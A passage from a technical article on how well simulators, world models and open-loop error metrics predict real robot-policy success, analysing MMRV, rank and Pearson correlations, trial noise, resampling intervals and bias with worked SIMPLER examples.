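| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed data | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed data | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

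"Trimmed" demonstrations begin when the demonstrator first moves, omitting the pause beforehand. The third column comes from simulated results in which every checkpoint trained on the same number of demonstrations had the same chance of success. Its values are close to the observed ones, so the error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did.

The last column compares only models trained on the same number of demonstrations. None of its five values is statistically distinguishable from zero, so the correlation essentially disappeared. Most checkpoints had only ten real trials, so a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed. But the SmolVLA models did behave differently in real trials. Four copies trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten trials, while their errors differed by only about 1%.

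Among different models trained on 200 demonstrations, those with the lowest error tended to do worst on the robot (ρ between error and success was +0.90 over the five rows of the table). Diffusion Policy with untrimmed data had the lowest error, yet it succeeded in 3 of 110 trials across all budgets. In 96% of its trials, the arm never left its starting position. Recorded demonstrations can't expose this failure because the demonstrator always moved. Part of the positive correlation may arise because the study measured error over 24 to 100 future steps, depending on the model.

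### A driving score compared with a driving simulator

Driving researchers have a similar test that takes little compute. *NAVSIM* (2024) describes a benchmark that scores a planner's intended path for the next four seconds while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. Its PDM score combines collisions, staying on the road, progress, comfort and the time left before a possible collision. The test is open-loop because the planner never responds to the consequences of its own driving. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives step by step and has to recover from its mistakes.

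*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* collected published PDM scores for eight driving systems and compared them with closed-loop scores on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. For this comparison, which involved no real driving, it reports a ρ of 0.90 and a τ of 0.79. Both figures are correct for the published table, where the PDM score puts 25 of the 28 pairs of systems in the same order as Bench2Drive. The PDM score swaps the top two systems and ranks SafeDrive third instead of fifth.

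The ranking errors here are the same size as SIMPLER's on the Coke can task, with three pairs in the wrong order and squared rank differences that sum to 8. But ρ is 0.90 here and 0.77 for SIMPLER, because this comparison has eight systems instead of six. Without the three weakest systems, which the PDM score ranks correctly, ρ falls to 0.60 and τ to 0.40. As with Pearson's r, including systems that are easy to rank raises the coefficient. This also matters for the larger comparison by Cao and colleagues, in which 40 of the 83 planners are variants of three simple rule-based designs.

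The paper attributes SafeDrive's drop to cautious driving, which Bench2Drive supposedly penalizes as too slow. This explanation is doubtful because, according to the same paper, the version of Bench2Drive used for these scores reports low speed separately and relaxes the time limit. SafeDrive also has a higher progress score than the two systems that overtake it in the ranking.

A high ρ among existing planners is also not good evidence that the PDM score will correctly rank planners trained to maximize it. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared planners before and after such training. For one version of a planner called ReCogDrive, the PDM score rose from 0.863 to 0.905, but its lane-keeping score fell from 0.860 to 0.802 and it complied less well with the direction of traffic. The PDM score gives no weight to driving direction. When the group constructed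 pairs of otherwise similar paths, those that went an average of 8.8 meters the wrong way scored practically the same as the correct ones. The training doesn't always do harm, since another planner, NoRD, improved on both the PDM score and most of the other measures. In closed-loop tests, however, some gains from the training became losses when the group changed how the simulated car carried out the planned path.

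## Mean maximum rank violation and what it hides

The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures ranking errors in units of real success rate. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The penalty for swapping two policies is small if they perform almost equally on the robot and large if they perform very differently, which neither Spearman's ρ nor Kendall's τ can reflect. Li and colleagues report MMRV alongside Pearson's r.

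### Calculating MMRV for the Coke can task

Take two policies, i and j, with real rates Rᵢ and Rⱼ and predicted rates Pᵢ and Pⱼ. Their rank violation is the gap between their real rates if the evaluator puts them in the wrong order, and 0 if the order is right:

V(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if (Pᵢ < Pⱼ) ≠ (Rᵢ < Rⱼ), and 0 otherwise

For each policy, we keep only its largest violation with any other policy. MMRV is the average of these values over all K policies:

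MMRV = (1/K) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j)

On SIMPLER's Coke can task, the simulation misorders three pairs, all among the best three policies.

| Policy | Real rate | Predicted rate | Violations | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (15% of training) | 0.920 | 0.710 | 0.013 with RT-2-X, 0.067 with RT-1 (converged) | 0.067 |
| RT-2-X | 0.907 | 0.787 | 0.013 with RT-1 (15%), 0.054 with RT-1 (converged) | 0.054 |
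| RT-1 (converged) | 0.853 | 0.857 | 0.067 with RT-1 (15%), 0.054 with RT-2-X | 0.067 |
| RT-1-X | 0.760 | 0.567 | None | 0 |
| Octo-Base | 0.293 | 0.170 | None | 0 |
| RT-1 (start of training) | 0.133 | 0.027 | None | 0 |

The last column sums to 0.188, and dividing by six gives an MMRV of 0.031. Real gaps this small may be only trial noise, as discussed in the next section.

### Why the formula takes this form

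MMRV was designed to weight ranking errors by the real gap. In the previous section's comparison of three tasks, Spearman's ρ was lowest for the Coke can task, where the errors were smallest. Across the same tasks, MMRV rises with the largest error: 0.031 for the Coke can, 0.055 for opening and closing drawers, and 0.111 for moving one object near another.

Li and colleagues describe the maximum as each policy's worst case, without discussing alternatives. One advantage of the maximum is that correct comparisons don't dilute a policy's worst error, as they would in a plain average. The average violation over all 15 Coke can pairs is only 0.009, because 12 of the pairs have a violation of zero. The maximum can also be used to calculate a limit on how much a developer can lose by trusting the evaluator's first choice, which a later section covers.

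The disadvantage is that larger errors hide smaller ones. Suppose the simulation had still put the converged RT-1 first but had ranked the other two top policies correctly relative to each other. Two pairs would be wrong instead of three, but MMRV would still be 0.031.

Averaging over policies makes the result depend on how many of them the errors affect. A single overall maximum would be the same for an evaluator that swaps one pair of policies as for one that swaps several pairs with equally large gaps. But the average also depends on the number of policies in the test. If an evaluator swaps one pair with a real gap of g and gets everything else right, MMRV is 2g/K for K policies. In SIMPLER's move-near task, one swapped pair among six policies, with a gap of 33 percentage points, gives an MMRV of 0.111. In its carrot-on-plate task, one swapped pair among three policies gives the same MMRV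 with a gap of only 17 points.

### Who pays for a tie

If two policies have the same predicted rate, the formula counts a violation only for the one with the lower real rate. The statement Pᵢ < Pⱼ is false whichever policy we call i, while Rᵢ < Rⱼ is true only when i is the policy with the lower real rate, so the two statements disagree only in that case. A tie in real rates never counts, because the gap is zero.

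*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the October 2026 study that used GPT-5 to judge generated videos, prints the formula with ">" where the SIMPLER paper has "<", so a predicted tie counts only against the policy with the higher real rate. The researchers write that they follow SIMPLER's official code. If so, the code and the SIMPLER paper differ on ties.

In that study, both versions of the rule give the same MMRV. The researchers compared six policies over the same 90 sessions and obtained an r of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002. The only violation comes from two policies with equal predicted rates whose real results differ by one success in 90, or 0.011. Dividing that gap by the six policies gives 0.002.

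The choice matters when there are more ties. The evaluator described in an earlier section only sorts SIMPLER's six Coke can policies into "strong" and "weak", which leaves seven pairs tied.

| Rule for predicted ties | "Strong" or "weak" only | Same score for all six |
|---|---|---|
| Count against the policy with the lower real rate (SIMPLER paper) | 0.067 | 0.28 |
| Count against the policy with the higher real rate | 0.093 | 0.51 |
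| Count against both | 0.147 | 0.72 |

SIMPLER's 0.031 is the same under all three rules because its scores have no ties. SIMPLER therefore ranks above the coarse evaluator under all three rules, but not under Spearman's ρ or tie-adjusted Kendall's τ.

The last column shows a weakness of the published rule. Random guessing would give an average MMRV of 0.51, calculated over every possible order of the six policies. An evaluator that assigns every policy the same score is no more informative than guessing, but its MMRV is only 0.28. A paper that reports MMRV should therefore state its tie rule and the number of predicted ties.

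### SIMPLER's comparison of three methods

Li and colleagues used MMRV and r to compare three ways of predicting how the six Google Robot policies would rank. Two were their own simulation methods, one using matched scenes (Visual Matching) and the other using visual variants (Variant Aggregation). The third measured the error of each policy's actions on 25 recorded demonstrations, without a simulator.

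Each cell gives MMRV, then r.

| Method | Coke can | Move near | Drawer tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched scenes | 0.031, 0.976 | 0.111, 0.855 | 0.027, 0.942 | 0.056, 0.924 |
| Visual variants | 0.084, 0.960 | 0.111, 0.887 | 0.235, 0.486 | 0.143, 0.778 |
| Error on demonstrations | 0.412, 0.464 | 0.408, 0.230 | 0.306, 0.231 | 0.375, 0.308 |

Both kinds of simulation did far better than the demonstration error. This agrees with the later finding, described in the previous section, that such errors predict real success poorly. But the comparison isn't entirely fair. No held-out demonstrations for the Google Robot were public, so the group used training demonstrations, and a policy can have a low error on those simply because it has memorized them.

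Matched scenes did better than visual variants mainly on the drawer tasks. RT-2-X ranked fourth of six at opening and closing drawers on the real robot, but first with visual variants. Li and colleagues attribute the variants' weaker results to policies that are sensitive to appearance, since the variants look less like the real scene.

On the Coke can task, a developer looking for the best policy would make the same choice with visual variants as with matched scenes. Both methods misorder the same top three policies. The variants have a higher MMRV only because they also swap the two weakest policies, Octo-Base and the earliest RT-1 checkpoint. Like the rank coefficients, MMRV gives no extra weight to errors at the top of the list.

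The two simulations have the same MMRV on the move-near task because both make the same single error, again involving Octo-Base and the earliest RT-1 checkpoint. Pearson's r is higher for the visual variants, 0.887 against 0.855, because their scores lie closer to a straight line. The tie matters more for choosing between policies, since both simulations rank them identically.

### Checking the published values

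The drawer figures in the 2024 preprint differ between tables because the summary averages two tasks. In the detailed results for matched scenes, opening and closing drawers has an MMRV of 0.055 and an r of 0.915, while putting an apple in a drawer has an MMRV of 0 and an r of 0.969. Averaging them to 0.027 and 0.942 gives each drawer task half the weight of the other tasks in the overall result. Weighting all four tasks equally gives an average MMRV of 0.049 and r of 0.93 for matched scenes, and 0.166 and 0.70 for visual variants, which does not change the conclusion.

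A few of the preprint's other values don't follow from its formula. In one test of drawer scenes with three policies, the only error is a predicted tie between two policies 11 points apart. The formula gives 0.111/3, or 0.037, but the table lists 0.111. In a test of how changes to the scene affect one policy, a published value of 0.125 matches the single largest violation, but the formula gives an average of 0.058.

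None of this affects the main comparison. Li and colleagues later published the work in the proceedings of the 2024 Conference on Robot Learning, and anyone who quotes the drawer figures should check them against that version. The *SimplerEnv* code page provides the real and simulated success rates and a function that calculates MMRV, so other groups can recompute the values or test their own evaluators on the same policies.

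### Predicted success rates can be far off

MMRV uses only the order of the predicted rates. It therefore stays the same if we replace them with any other numbers in the same order, even if every prediction becomes badly wrong. Pearson's r also stays the same when the predictions are shifted or rescaled, but unlike MMRV, it can change under a nonlinear transformation that keeps their order.

In several of SIMPLER's own tests, MMRV stayed the same while other metrics changed. MMRV was 0.031 for all 16 combinations of can mass and gripper friction that Li and colleagues tried, while r varied slightly. When they rendered the drawer scene in seven ways, five versions had an MMRV of 0.087, but the average difference between real and predicted success rates in those five ranged from 20 to 33 percentage points.

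On the move-near task in the simulator Isaac Sim, the best of five policies succeeded in 63% of real trials but only 15% of simulated ones. Yet the MMRV is 0.053, lower than the 0.133 for the same policies with matched scenes in the default simulator, where the predicted rates were much closer to the real ones. Isaac Sim's MMRV is lower because it misorders two policies whose real success rates differ by 13 percentage points, while the default simulator misorders two that differ by 33.

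MMRV can be perfect even when a simulation greatly underestimates an effect. Li and colleagues measured how much five kinds of change, such as new lighting or a different camera position, affected the success rate of one RT-1 model. The simulation put the five changes in the right order of severity, with table texture above lighting, so MMRV was 0. But a new table texture changed the real success rate by 39 points on average and the simulated one by only 14.

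Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and complement MMRV with a separate statistical test of absolute performance. In that test, simulated and real results on the Coke can task differed significantly for three of the six policies.

MMRV does rise when a fault changes the order of the policies. Deliberately mistuning the stiffness and damping of the simulated arm raised MMRV on the Coke can task from 0.031 to 0.070 with one setting and to 0.100 with another.

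MMRV can also jump because of a trivial change in the predictions, since each violation is weighted by the full gap between the two real success rates, however close the predicted rates are. In the move-near task with matched scenes, the predicted rates of Octo-Base and the earliest RT-1 checkpoint are less than one point apart. If that checkpoint had succeeded in three fewer of its 240 simulated episodes, the order would have been right and MMRV would have fallen from 0.111 to 0. Pearson's r would hardly have changed, and the simulation's main fault here would have remained, which is that it greatly underestimates Octo-Base's real success rate of 35%.

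### Similar policies always give a low MMRV

MMRV can't exceed the gap between the best and worst real success rates, because no single rank violation can. If all the policies' real success rates are within five percentage points of each other, MMRV is at most 0.05, and if every policy fails every real trial, it is 0, whatever the evaluator predicts. MMRV must also be small when all the policies are close to perfect, a case discussed in a later section on safety decisions.

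The simulation completely reverses the order of the best three Coke can policies. MMRV for these three alone is 0.062, which looks good but is the worst value possible given their real rates. Pearson's r for the same three is below −0.9, so it at least shows the reversal.

On SIMPLER's block-stacking task, only one of the three policies ever stacked the blocks on the real robot, and the error on demonstrations ranked that policy last. The policy succeeded in 12.5% of its trials, so the MMRV was 0.125, the highest that any ranking of the three could have produced. Yet this is only slightly higher than the 0.111 of matched scenes on the move-near task.

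MMRV can't be high when all the policies are about equally good. This is partly deliberate, because choosing the wrong policy then loses little performance. But the low value misleads readers who take it as evidence that the simulator can tell policies apart, and who expect it to do so for other policies with larger differences.

### Adding easy policies lowers the average

MMRV can also fall without any change in the evaluator's errors. Li and colleagues added a seventh policy to the Coke can test, a version of RT-1 trained only on Coke can demonstrations. It succeeded in 68% of real trials and 40% of simulated ones, which placed it fifth in both rankings. The same three pairs were in the wrong order, and MMRV fell from 0.031 to 0.027 only because the sum of the largest violations was now divided by seven instead of six. Meanwhile, r worsened from 0.976 to 0.959. The group reasonably took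 both values as evidence that the simulation also works for a policy with a narrower training set.

A research group could make an evaluator look better by adding six policies that never move the arm. These policies would score zero in both tests and halve MMRV to 0.016.

### Comparing MMRV with a reversed ranking

An MMRV is easier to interpret when compared with the highest value that the real success rates allow. An evaluator reaches this maximum by ranking all the policies in exactly the reverse order, and we can calculate it without running a simulation. For each policy, we take the larger of the distances from its real success rate to the best and worst real rates, then average these over all policies. The maximum for the Coke can task is 0.72, so SIMPLER's 0.031 is about 4% of it.

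| Task | MMRV of reversed order | Matched scenes | Visual variants | Error on demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a Coke can | 0.72 | 4% | 12% | 57% |
| Move one object near another | 0.57 | 19% | 19% | 71% |
| Open or close a drawer | 0.70 | 8% | 46% | 50% |
| Put an apple in a drawer | 0.33 | 0% | 44% | 80% |

The last three columns give each method's MMRV as a share of the maximum. By this measure, the results with visual variants are almost equally poor for the apple and drawer tasks, although their MMRVs are 0.148 and 0.321 respectively. The apple task has the lower MMRV because its real success rates are closer together, ranging from 0 to 41%.

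A second reference point is the MMRV of random guessing, which averages 0.40 over all possible orders of the policies on the move-near task. Ranking the policies by their error on demonstrations gives an MMRV of 0.408, no better than chance.

Adding the seventh Coke can policy still lowers the share slightly, from 4.3% to 3.8%, so these comparisons don't solve every problem. But for the best three policies alone, the share is 100%, which makes the complete reversal obvious.

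### What SimFoundry's 0.018 can mean

*SimFoundry*, which builds simulated scenes automatically from a single video, reports an average MMRV of 0.018 and an average r of 0.911 over seven tasks. Not all of the five policy architectures mentioned in its abstract ran on every task. The researchers tested five general-purpose policies, without further training, on four easier tasks. On three harder tasks, they tested only three policies, each first trained on 50 real demonstrations per task. They chose separate tasks for the two groups to avoid tests in which the policies never succeed. This was sensible, since a task that every policy fails would have contributed an MMRV of 0 and made the average look better.

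Even so, different simulators could have the same average of 0.018. One might make a small error on every task, such as swapping two policies 3 to 5 points apart. Another might rank the policies perfectly on six tasks but swap two policies 19 points apart on one of the harder tasks. The first simulator would be safe for almost any choice between these policies, while the second would be seriously wrong on one task.

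SimFoundry's lower average (0.018, against 0.056 for SIMPLER) also doesn't mean that it ranks policies three times as well, because the two projects used different robots, tasks and policies. SIMPLER's set included a checkpoint from the very start of training, which allows much larger violations than a set of capable policies would.

SimFoundry's comparison with PolaRiS is better evidence, because the researchers ran the same real-world policies in both simulators. The average r was more than 0.59 higher in SimFoundry. The researchers didn't give the policies the extra training on simulated images that Jain and colleagues found necessary for PolaRiS, so the result applies only when a developer wants to test an existing policy without retraining it.

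## How few policies and trials limit every metric

A validation has two sources of random error. Each real success rate comes from a limited number of episodes and would change somewhat if the researchers repeated them. Each metric comes from a limited number of policies and would change if the researchers chose different ones. Running more episodes per policy reduces the first error but does little to reduce the second.

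### Too few trials to rank the best policies

If a policy's true success rate is p, the rate measured over n independent episodes has a standard error (its typical random deviation from p) of √[p(1 − p)/n]. For p = 0.9 and n = 75, the standard error is 0.035. The difference between two such measured rates has a standard error of about 0.05.

In SIMPLER's Coke can task, the two best policies succeeded in 69 and 68 of 75 real trials, so their order depends on a single trial. The largest gap counted in the task's MMRV of 0.031 is the five-trial difference between first and third place, which is 0.067 in success rate, or about 1.3 standard errors. If we assume nothing beforehand about the first- and third-placed policies, there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that the third is really better than the first. The real trials can't establish the order of the top three policies, so they can't show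 that the simulated order is wrong.

Telling the Coke can policies apart would take far more trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, estimates that distinguishing success rates of 0.6 and 0.7 takes about 356 trials per policy, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The same calculation gives about 350 trials per policy to distinguish the first Coke can policy from the third, and about 7,000 to distinguish the first from the second.

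Commonly recommended trial counts are too low to detect small differences reliably. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, suggests at least 100 episodes per task to detect differences of less than 10 points. But with 100 episodes per policy, a statistical test would detect the difference between success rates of 0.6 and 0.7 only about a third of the time. Many robot studies run only 20 trials per policy, and according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), even an observed difference of 18 points then leaves more than a one-in-ten chance that the policy that scored lower is really the better one.

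These figures assume independent trials. Li and colleagues placed the can at fixed grid positions instead of random ones, so the formula probably overstates their noise a little. Trials that share an operator or a long session can have correlated errors, and then the formula understates the noise.

Researchers can also use their trials more efficiently. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) describes a sequential test that stops early when two policies differ clearly and continues when they are close. Scoring partial progress can also reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case in which 18 trials with graded scores established a difference that would have needed 80 trials scored only as success or failure.

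### When the simulated order is uncertain

SIMPLER misorders one pair of policies on the move-near task, Octo-Base and the earliest RT-1 checkpoint. Their real order is clear, since the real gap is about five standard errors. Their simulated order is uncertain because the simulated gap is less than one point, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. Simulated episodes are easy to run, and several thousand more would show whether the worse policy really scores higher in simulation.

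*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* measured how quickly MMRV falls as random errors in the evaluator's scores shrink. It added simulated errors to the real rates in nine published tables, 4,000 times for each table and error size. Each halving of the errors, from 0.08 down to 0.01, divided the average MMRV by about 2.8. MMRV falls faster than the errors because small errors can reverse only the closest pairs of policies, which have small violations.

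### What a perfect evaluator would score

Noise in the real trials can create rank violations even when the evaluator is exactly right. Suppose three of six policies have true success rates of 0.901, 0.900 and 0.899, the other three are much worse and far apart, and the evaluator reports all six true rates. The order of the best three measured in the real trials is practically random, so it usually differs from the evaluator's correct order, and MMRV counts each difference as the evaluator's error.

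| Real trials per policy | Standard error of the best three rates | Average MMRV of the perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.067 | 0.030 |
| 75 | 0.035 | 0.016 |
| 300 | 0.017 | 0.008 |

With 75 trials per policy, the perfect evaluator would have an MMRV of 0.031 or worse in about one in six validations. SIMPLER's MMRV of 0.031 on the Coke can task is therefore compatible with no ranking error.

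Any research group can estimate the range of metric values that a perfect evaluator could get on its data. The group treats the measured real success rates as the true rates, generates new sets of trials from them on a computer, and calculates the metric between the assumed rates and each new set. An evaluator that scores within this range may still be wrong, but the validation has too few trials to show it.

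### How often guessing succeeds

With few policies, an evaluator with no predictive power can score well by chance. The table gives the probability that a random ranking of the policies matches their real ranking exactly, and the probability that r exceeds 0.9 when the predicted and real rates are unrelated and follow normal distributions. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for an observed r of 0.9.

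| Policies | Random order is perfect | Unrelated scores give r above 0.9 | Interval for r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 6 | 14% | Undefined |
| 4 | 1 in 24 | 5% | −0.45 to 1.00 |
| 5 | 1 in 120 | 1.9% | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 6 | 1 in 720 | 0.7% | 0.33 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 1 in 3.6 million | 0.02% | 0.62 to 0.98 |

Testing the same three policies on several tasks adds less evidence than the number of tasks suggests. Li and colleagues ran three policies on four WidowX tasks and obtained an MMRV of 0 on three of them. The simulation ranked Octo-Small first, Octo-Base second and RT-1-X third on every task, except that the last two tied on block stacking. Guessing that order once and using it for every task would give the same four MMRVs, and a random guess would pick that order one time in six.

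### A permutation test on the Coke can task

A permutation test measures how often randomly assigning the predicted rates to the policies would do as well as the real evaluator. Six policies allow only 720 assignments, so we can calculate this frequency exactly.

| Metric | Value | Assignments at least as good | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.976 | 6 (0.8%) | 0.79 to 1.00 |
| MMRV | 0.031 | 7 (1.0%) | — |
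| Spearman's ρ | 0.77 | 37 (5.1%) | −0.26 to 0.98 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.60 | 49 (6.8%) | −0.22 to 0.92 |

The simulation is clearly better than guessing as measured by r and MMRV. The rank coefficients fall just short of the usual 5% significance threshold because they give more weight to the reversal among the best three policies.

The six assignments counted in the result for r keep the three weaker policies in their correct places and cover every possible order of the best three. SIMPLER's actual order has the lowest r of the six. The test therefore supports only the claim that the simulation can be used to identify the three weaker policies.

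The intervals in both tables come from the Fisher transformation, a standard method that Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, set out for all three coefficients. For Pearson's r over K policies, the 95% interval is

tanh[ artanh(r) ± 1.96 / √(K − 3) ]

With three policies, the formula divides by zero. For ρ, 1.96 is multiplied by √(1 + ρ²/2). For τ, 1.96 is multiplied by √0.437, and K − 4 replaces K − 3.

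### Hand-picked policies are not a random sample

The Fisher interval estimates the correlation over a whole population of policies. It assumes that the tested policies are a random sample from that population and that their scores are roughly normal. Robot validations rarely meet either condition. Three of SIMPLER's six Google Robot policies are checkpoints of the same model, and a developer comparing finished policies would never sample from a population that included the earliest checkpoint. The interval of 0.79 to 1.00 shows how imprecise an estimate from six policies is, but it doesn't predict r for another six.

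*Beckmann World Models* (2026) compares a world model with a simulator on seven checkpoints of one policy, with 300 pairs of trials per checkpoint. It rightly calls the correlation merely descriptive because there are only seven checkpoints. The 300 pairs make each checkpoint's average precise, but the checkpoints all come from a single training run.

Pooling tasks adds data points without adding policies. If the 16 points behind the pooled ρ of 0.851 in *H2RBench* were independent, the confidence interval would be about 0.55 to 0.96. But they come from four methods tested on four tasks, so one method that does unexpectedly badly in simulation can shift four points at once. The real uncertainty is therefore probably larger.

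### Noise lowers r on average

Random errors in the real or predicted rates scatter the points around the line, which lowers r on average. This effect, called attenuation, depends on the reliability of each set of rates, which is the share of its variance that comes from true differences between policies. The expected r is roughly the noise-free r multiplied by √(reliability of the real rates × reliability of the predicted rates). The usual correction divides the observed r by this square root.

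| Coke can policies | Observed r | Factor | Corrected r |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.976 | 0.99 | 0.985 |
| Best four | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Best three | −0.94 | Undefined | Undefined |

For all six policies, trial noise hardly matters because their success rates are so far apart. For the best four, even an evaluator that matched the true rates exactly would have an expected r of only about 0.84. For the best three, the correction cannot be computed, because their measured success rates vary slightly less than expected from trial noise alone, so the estimated reliability is negative and has no real square root.

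The correction is unstable with few policies because it divides by a quantity that is hard to estimate. If the best four policies had happened to give an r of 0.90, the corrected value would have been 1.09, which is impossible. Reporting the observed r next to the r expected from a perfect evaluator is safer.

Attenuation could also explain some published trends. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared eight policies' results in a world model with their results on the RoboArena leaderboard and obtained an r of 0.989. The correlation rose with the number of simulated trials, which they attribute to a greater variety of scenes and tasks. That may be right, but r would also rise if the extra trials only reduced the noise.

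Real and simulated results sometimes share the same noise. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the world model generated videos from recorded actions, so a policy that was unlucky in the real sessions probably had some of the same failures in the videos. This may be partly why the study's MMRV is only 0.002. Such a validation tests how well the world model reproduces recorded attempts, and new attempts by the same policies would show more disagreement between real and simulated results.

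### Resampling episodes, policies or both

Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty without assuming normal distributions. The researcher repeatedly draws a data set of the same size from the original one, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the metric each time. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. The researcher can resample the episodes, the policies or both. Resampling only the episodes gives an interval for new trials of the same policies. To cover new policies as well, the researcher has to resample both.

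Deutsch and colleagues tested these choices on automatic scores for text summaries, where summarization systems correspond to policies and documents to starting conditions. They split the systems and documents in half, calculated a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half.

| Method | Intervals containing the held-out correlation, in three data sets |
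|---|---|
| Resample documents only | 58%, 70%, 68% |
| Resample systems only | 76%, 81%, 80% |
| Fisher transformation | 72%, 87%, 85% |
| Resample both | 82%, 98%, 94% |

This test is demanding because the held-out correlation is also noisy. Still, intervals from resampling only the documents were much too narrow for predicting results on new systems. The data sets had 16 to 58 systems, which is more than the number of policies in most robot validations.

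No resampling method can make up for having very few policies. With three policies, 21 of the 27 possible resamples contain only one or two distinct policies, and in those 21, r is either undefined or exactly 1 or −1.

Running more simulated episodes doesn't make up for having few policies. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) increased its simulated tests to 200 starting states per policy, which narrowed the intervals for the simulated success rates and made the correlation more stable, but the number of policies stayed the same. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) measured the effect of scoring more documents automatically without collecting more human ratings. Intervals for the correlation shrank by 12–14% when they allowed for both new summarization systems and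 new documents, and by 1–6% when they allowed only for new systems.

A useful report states the number of policies, the number of real and simulated episodes behind each rate, and what the researchers resampled. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) comes close to this standard. It compares two measures of the error in a policy's actions and gives a 95% interval for each measure's correlation with real performance and for the difference between the two correlations. The better measure has an r of −0.74 (95% interval −0.78 to −0.68). This interval is narrow partly because it reflects only the uncertainty from the limited number of real trials, not from the choice of policies.

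### Comparing two evaluators

Claims that one evaluator is better than another usually rest on a small difference between two correlations or two MMRVs. Both evaluators are compared against the same noisy real results, so the comparison should use the same resampled data for both and calculate an interval for the difference. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) does this for two reconstructions of the same scenes. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, distinguishing two correlations takes several hundred pairs of real and simulated trials, which should come from a shared benchmark rather than a single paper.

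Another option is a permutation test. Deutsch and colleagues put both evaluators' scores on the same scale, swap them at random, and count how often the difference in correlation is at least as large as the observed one. If we swap all of a policy's scores together, three policies allow only eight arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 12.5%, which is above the 5% threshold. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports a higher r and a lower MMRV for its world model than for an earlier one, using three policies with five real trials each per task. The improvement may be real, but three policies are too few to show that it would hold for others.

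In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (November 2026), Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues found that standard simulated tests can hide large differences between policies. On one set of LIBERO simulator tasks, two policies each succeeded about 98% of the time from the standard starting positions. When the group moved the target object by 4 to 12 cm, to places where a third policy usually succeeded, the first two policies' success rates were 22.1% and 89.5%.

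The group then tested whether scores at such displaced positions predict real-robot rankings better than standard scores. They ran five checkpoints for 3,876 episodes in SimplerEnv and compared both sets of scores with published real-robot results.

| Simulated score | Kendall's τ | MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| Standard positions | 0.60 | 0.064 |
| Displaced positions | 0.60 | 0.056 |

The 95% interval for the difference in MMRV between the two scores runs from −0.09 to +0.10. The observed difference of 0.008 is much smaller than this range, so the data don't show which score is better. They also don't show that the two are equally good, because the interval includes differences of 0.09, which is larger than either MMRV. Ide and colleagues write that the displaced positions agree with real rankings "as well as the standard score does". This is accurate for the observed values but not established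 for other checkpoints or new trials.

The interval also understates the total uncertainty. The group calculated it by drawing plausible true success rates for the real robot, given the published numbers of successes and failures, while keeping the simulated scores and the five checkpoints fixed. With only five checkpoints, a random order would reach a τ of 0.60 or higher about 12% of the time, no matter how many simulated episodes were run.

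## Why correct ranking is not an accurate success rate

An evaluator can rank every policy correctly and still be badly wrong about how often each one succeeds. The ranking depends only on the differences between policies, so adding the same error to every predicted success rate leaves it unchanged. Measuring that error requires metrics that compare predicted success rates with actual ones.

### Bias, mean absolute error and concordance

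Bias is the average of predicted minus real success rate. Mean absolute error is the average size of that difference, whatever its sign:

bias = (1/K) Σ (Pₖ − Rₖ)

mean absolute error = (1/K) Σ |Pₖ − Rₖ|

For SIMPLER's Coke can task, the errors are as follows.

| Policy | Real rate | Predicted rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (15% of training) | 0.920 | 0.710 | −0.210 |
| RT-2-X | 0.907 | 0.787 | −0.120 |
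| RT-1 (converged) | 0.853 | 0.857 | +0.004 |
| RT-1-X | 0.760 | 0.567 | −0.193 |
| Octo-Base | 0.293 | 0.170 | −0.123 |
| RT-1 (start of training) | 0.133 | 0.027 | −0.106 |

The bias is −0.125 and the mean absolute error is 0.126. They are almost the same size because five of the six errors are negative and the sixth is tiny. If an evaluator overestimates some policies and underestimates others, the bias can be close to zero while the mean absolute error is large, so a paper should report both.

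A third metric, the concordance correlation coefficient, combines correlation and accuracy in one number. The statistician Lawrence Lin proposed it in 1989:

concordance = 2 s_RP / [s_R² + s_P² + (R̄ − P̄)²]

Here s_RP is the covariance of the real and predicted rates, and s_R² and s_P² are their variances. The coefficient is 1 only if every predicted rate equals the real one. On the Coke can task it is 2 × 0.0956 / (0.0978 + 0.0981 + 0.0155), or 0.90, compared with an r of 0.976. The two sets of rates have almost the same variance, so the coefficient is lower than r almost entirely because their averages differ.

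A concordance of 0.90 sounds better than an average error of 13 percentage points, though both describe the same results. Like r, concordance depends on how widely the policies' success rates vary. Leaving out the two weakest policies lowers it to 0.26, while the bias (−0.130) and the mean absolute error (0.132) hardly change. Bias and mean absolute error are also easier to use because they are in units of success rate.

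### Correlation is not agreement

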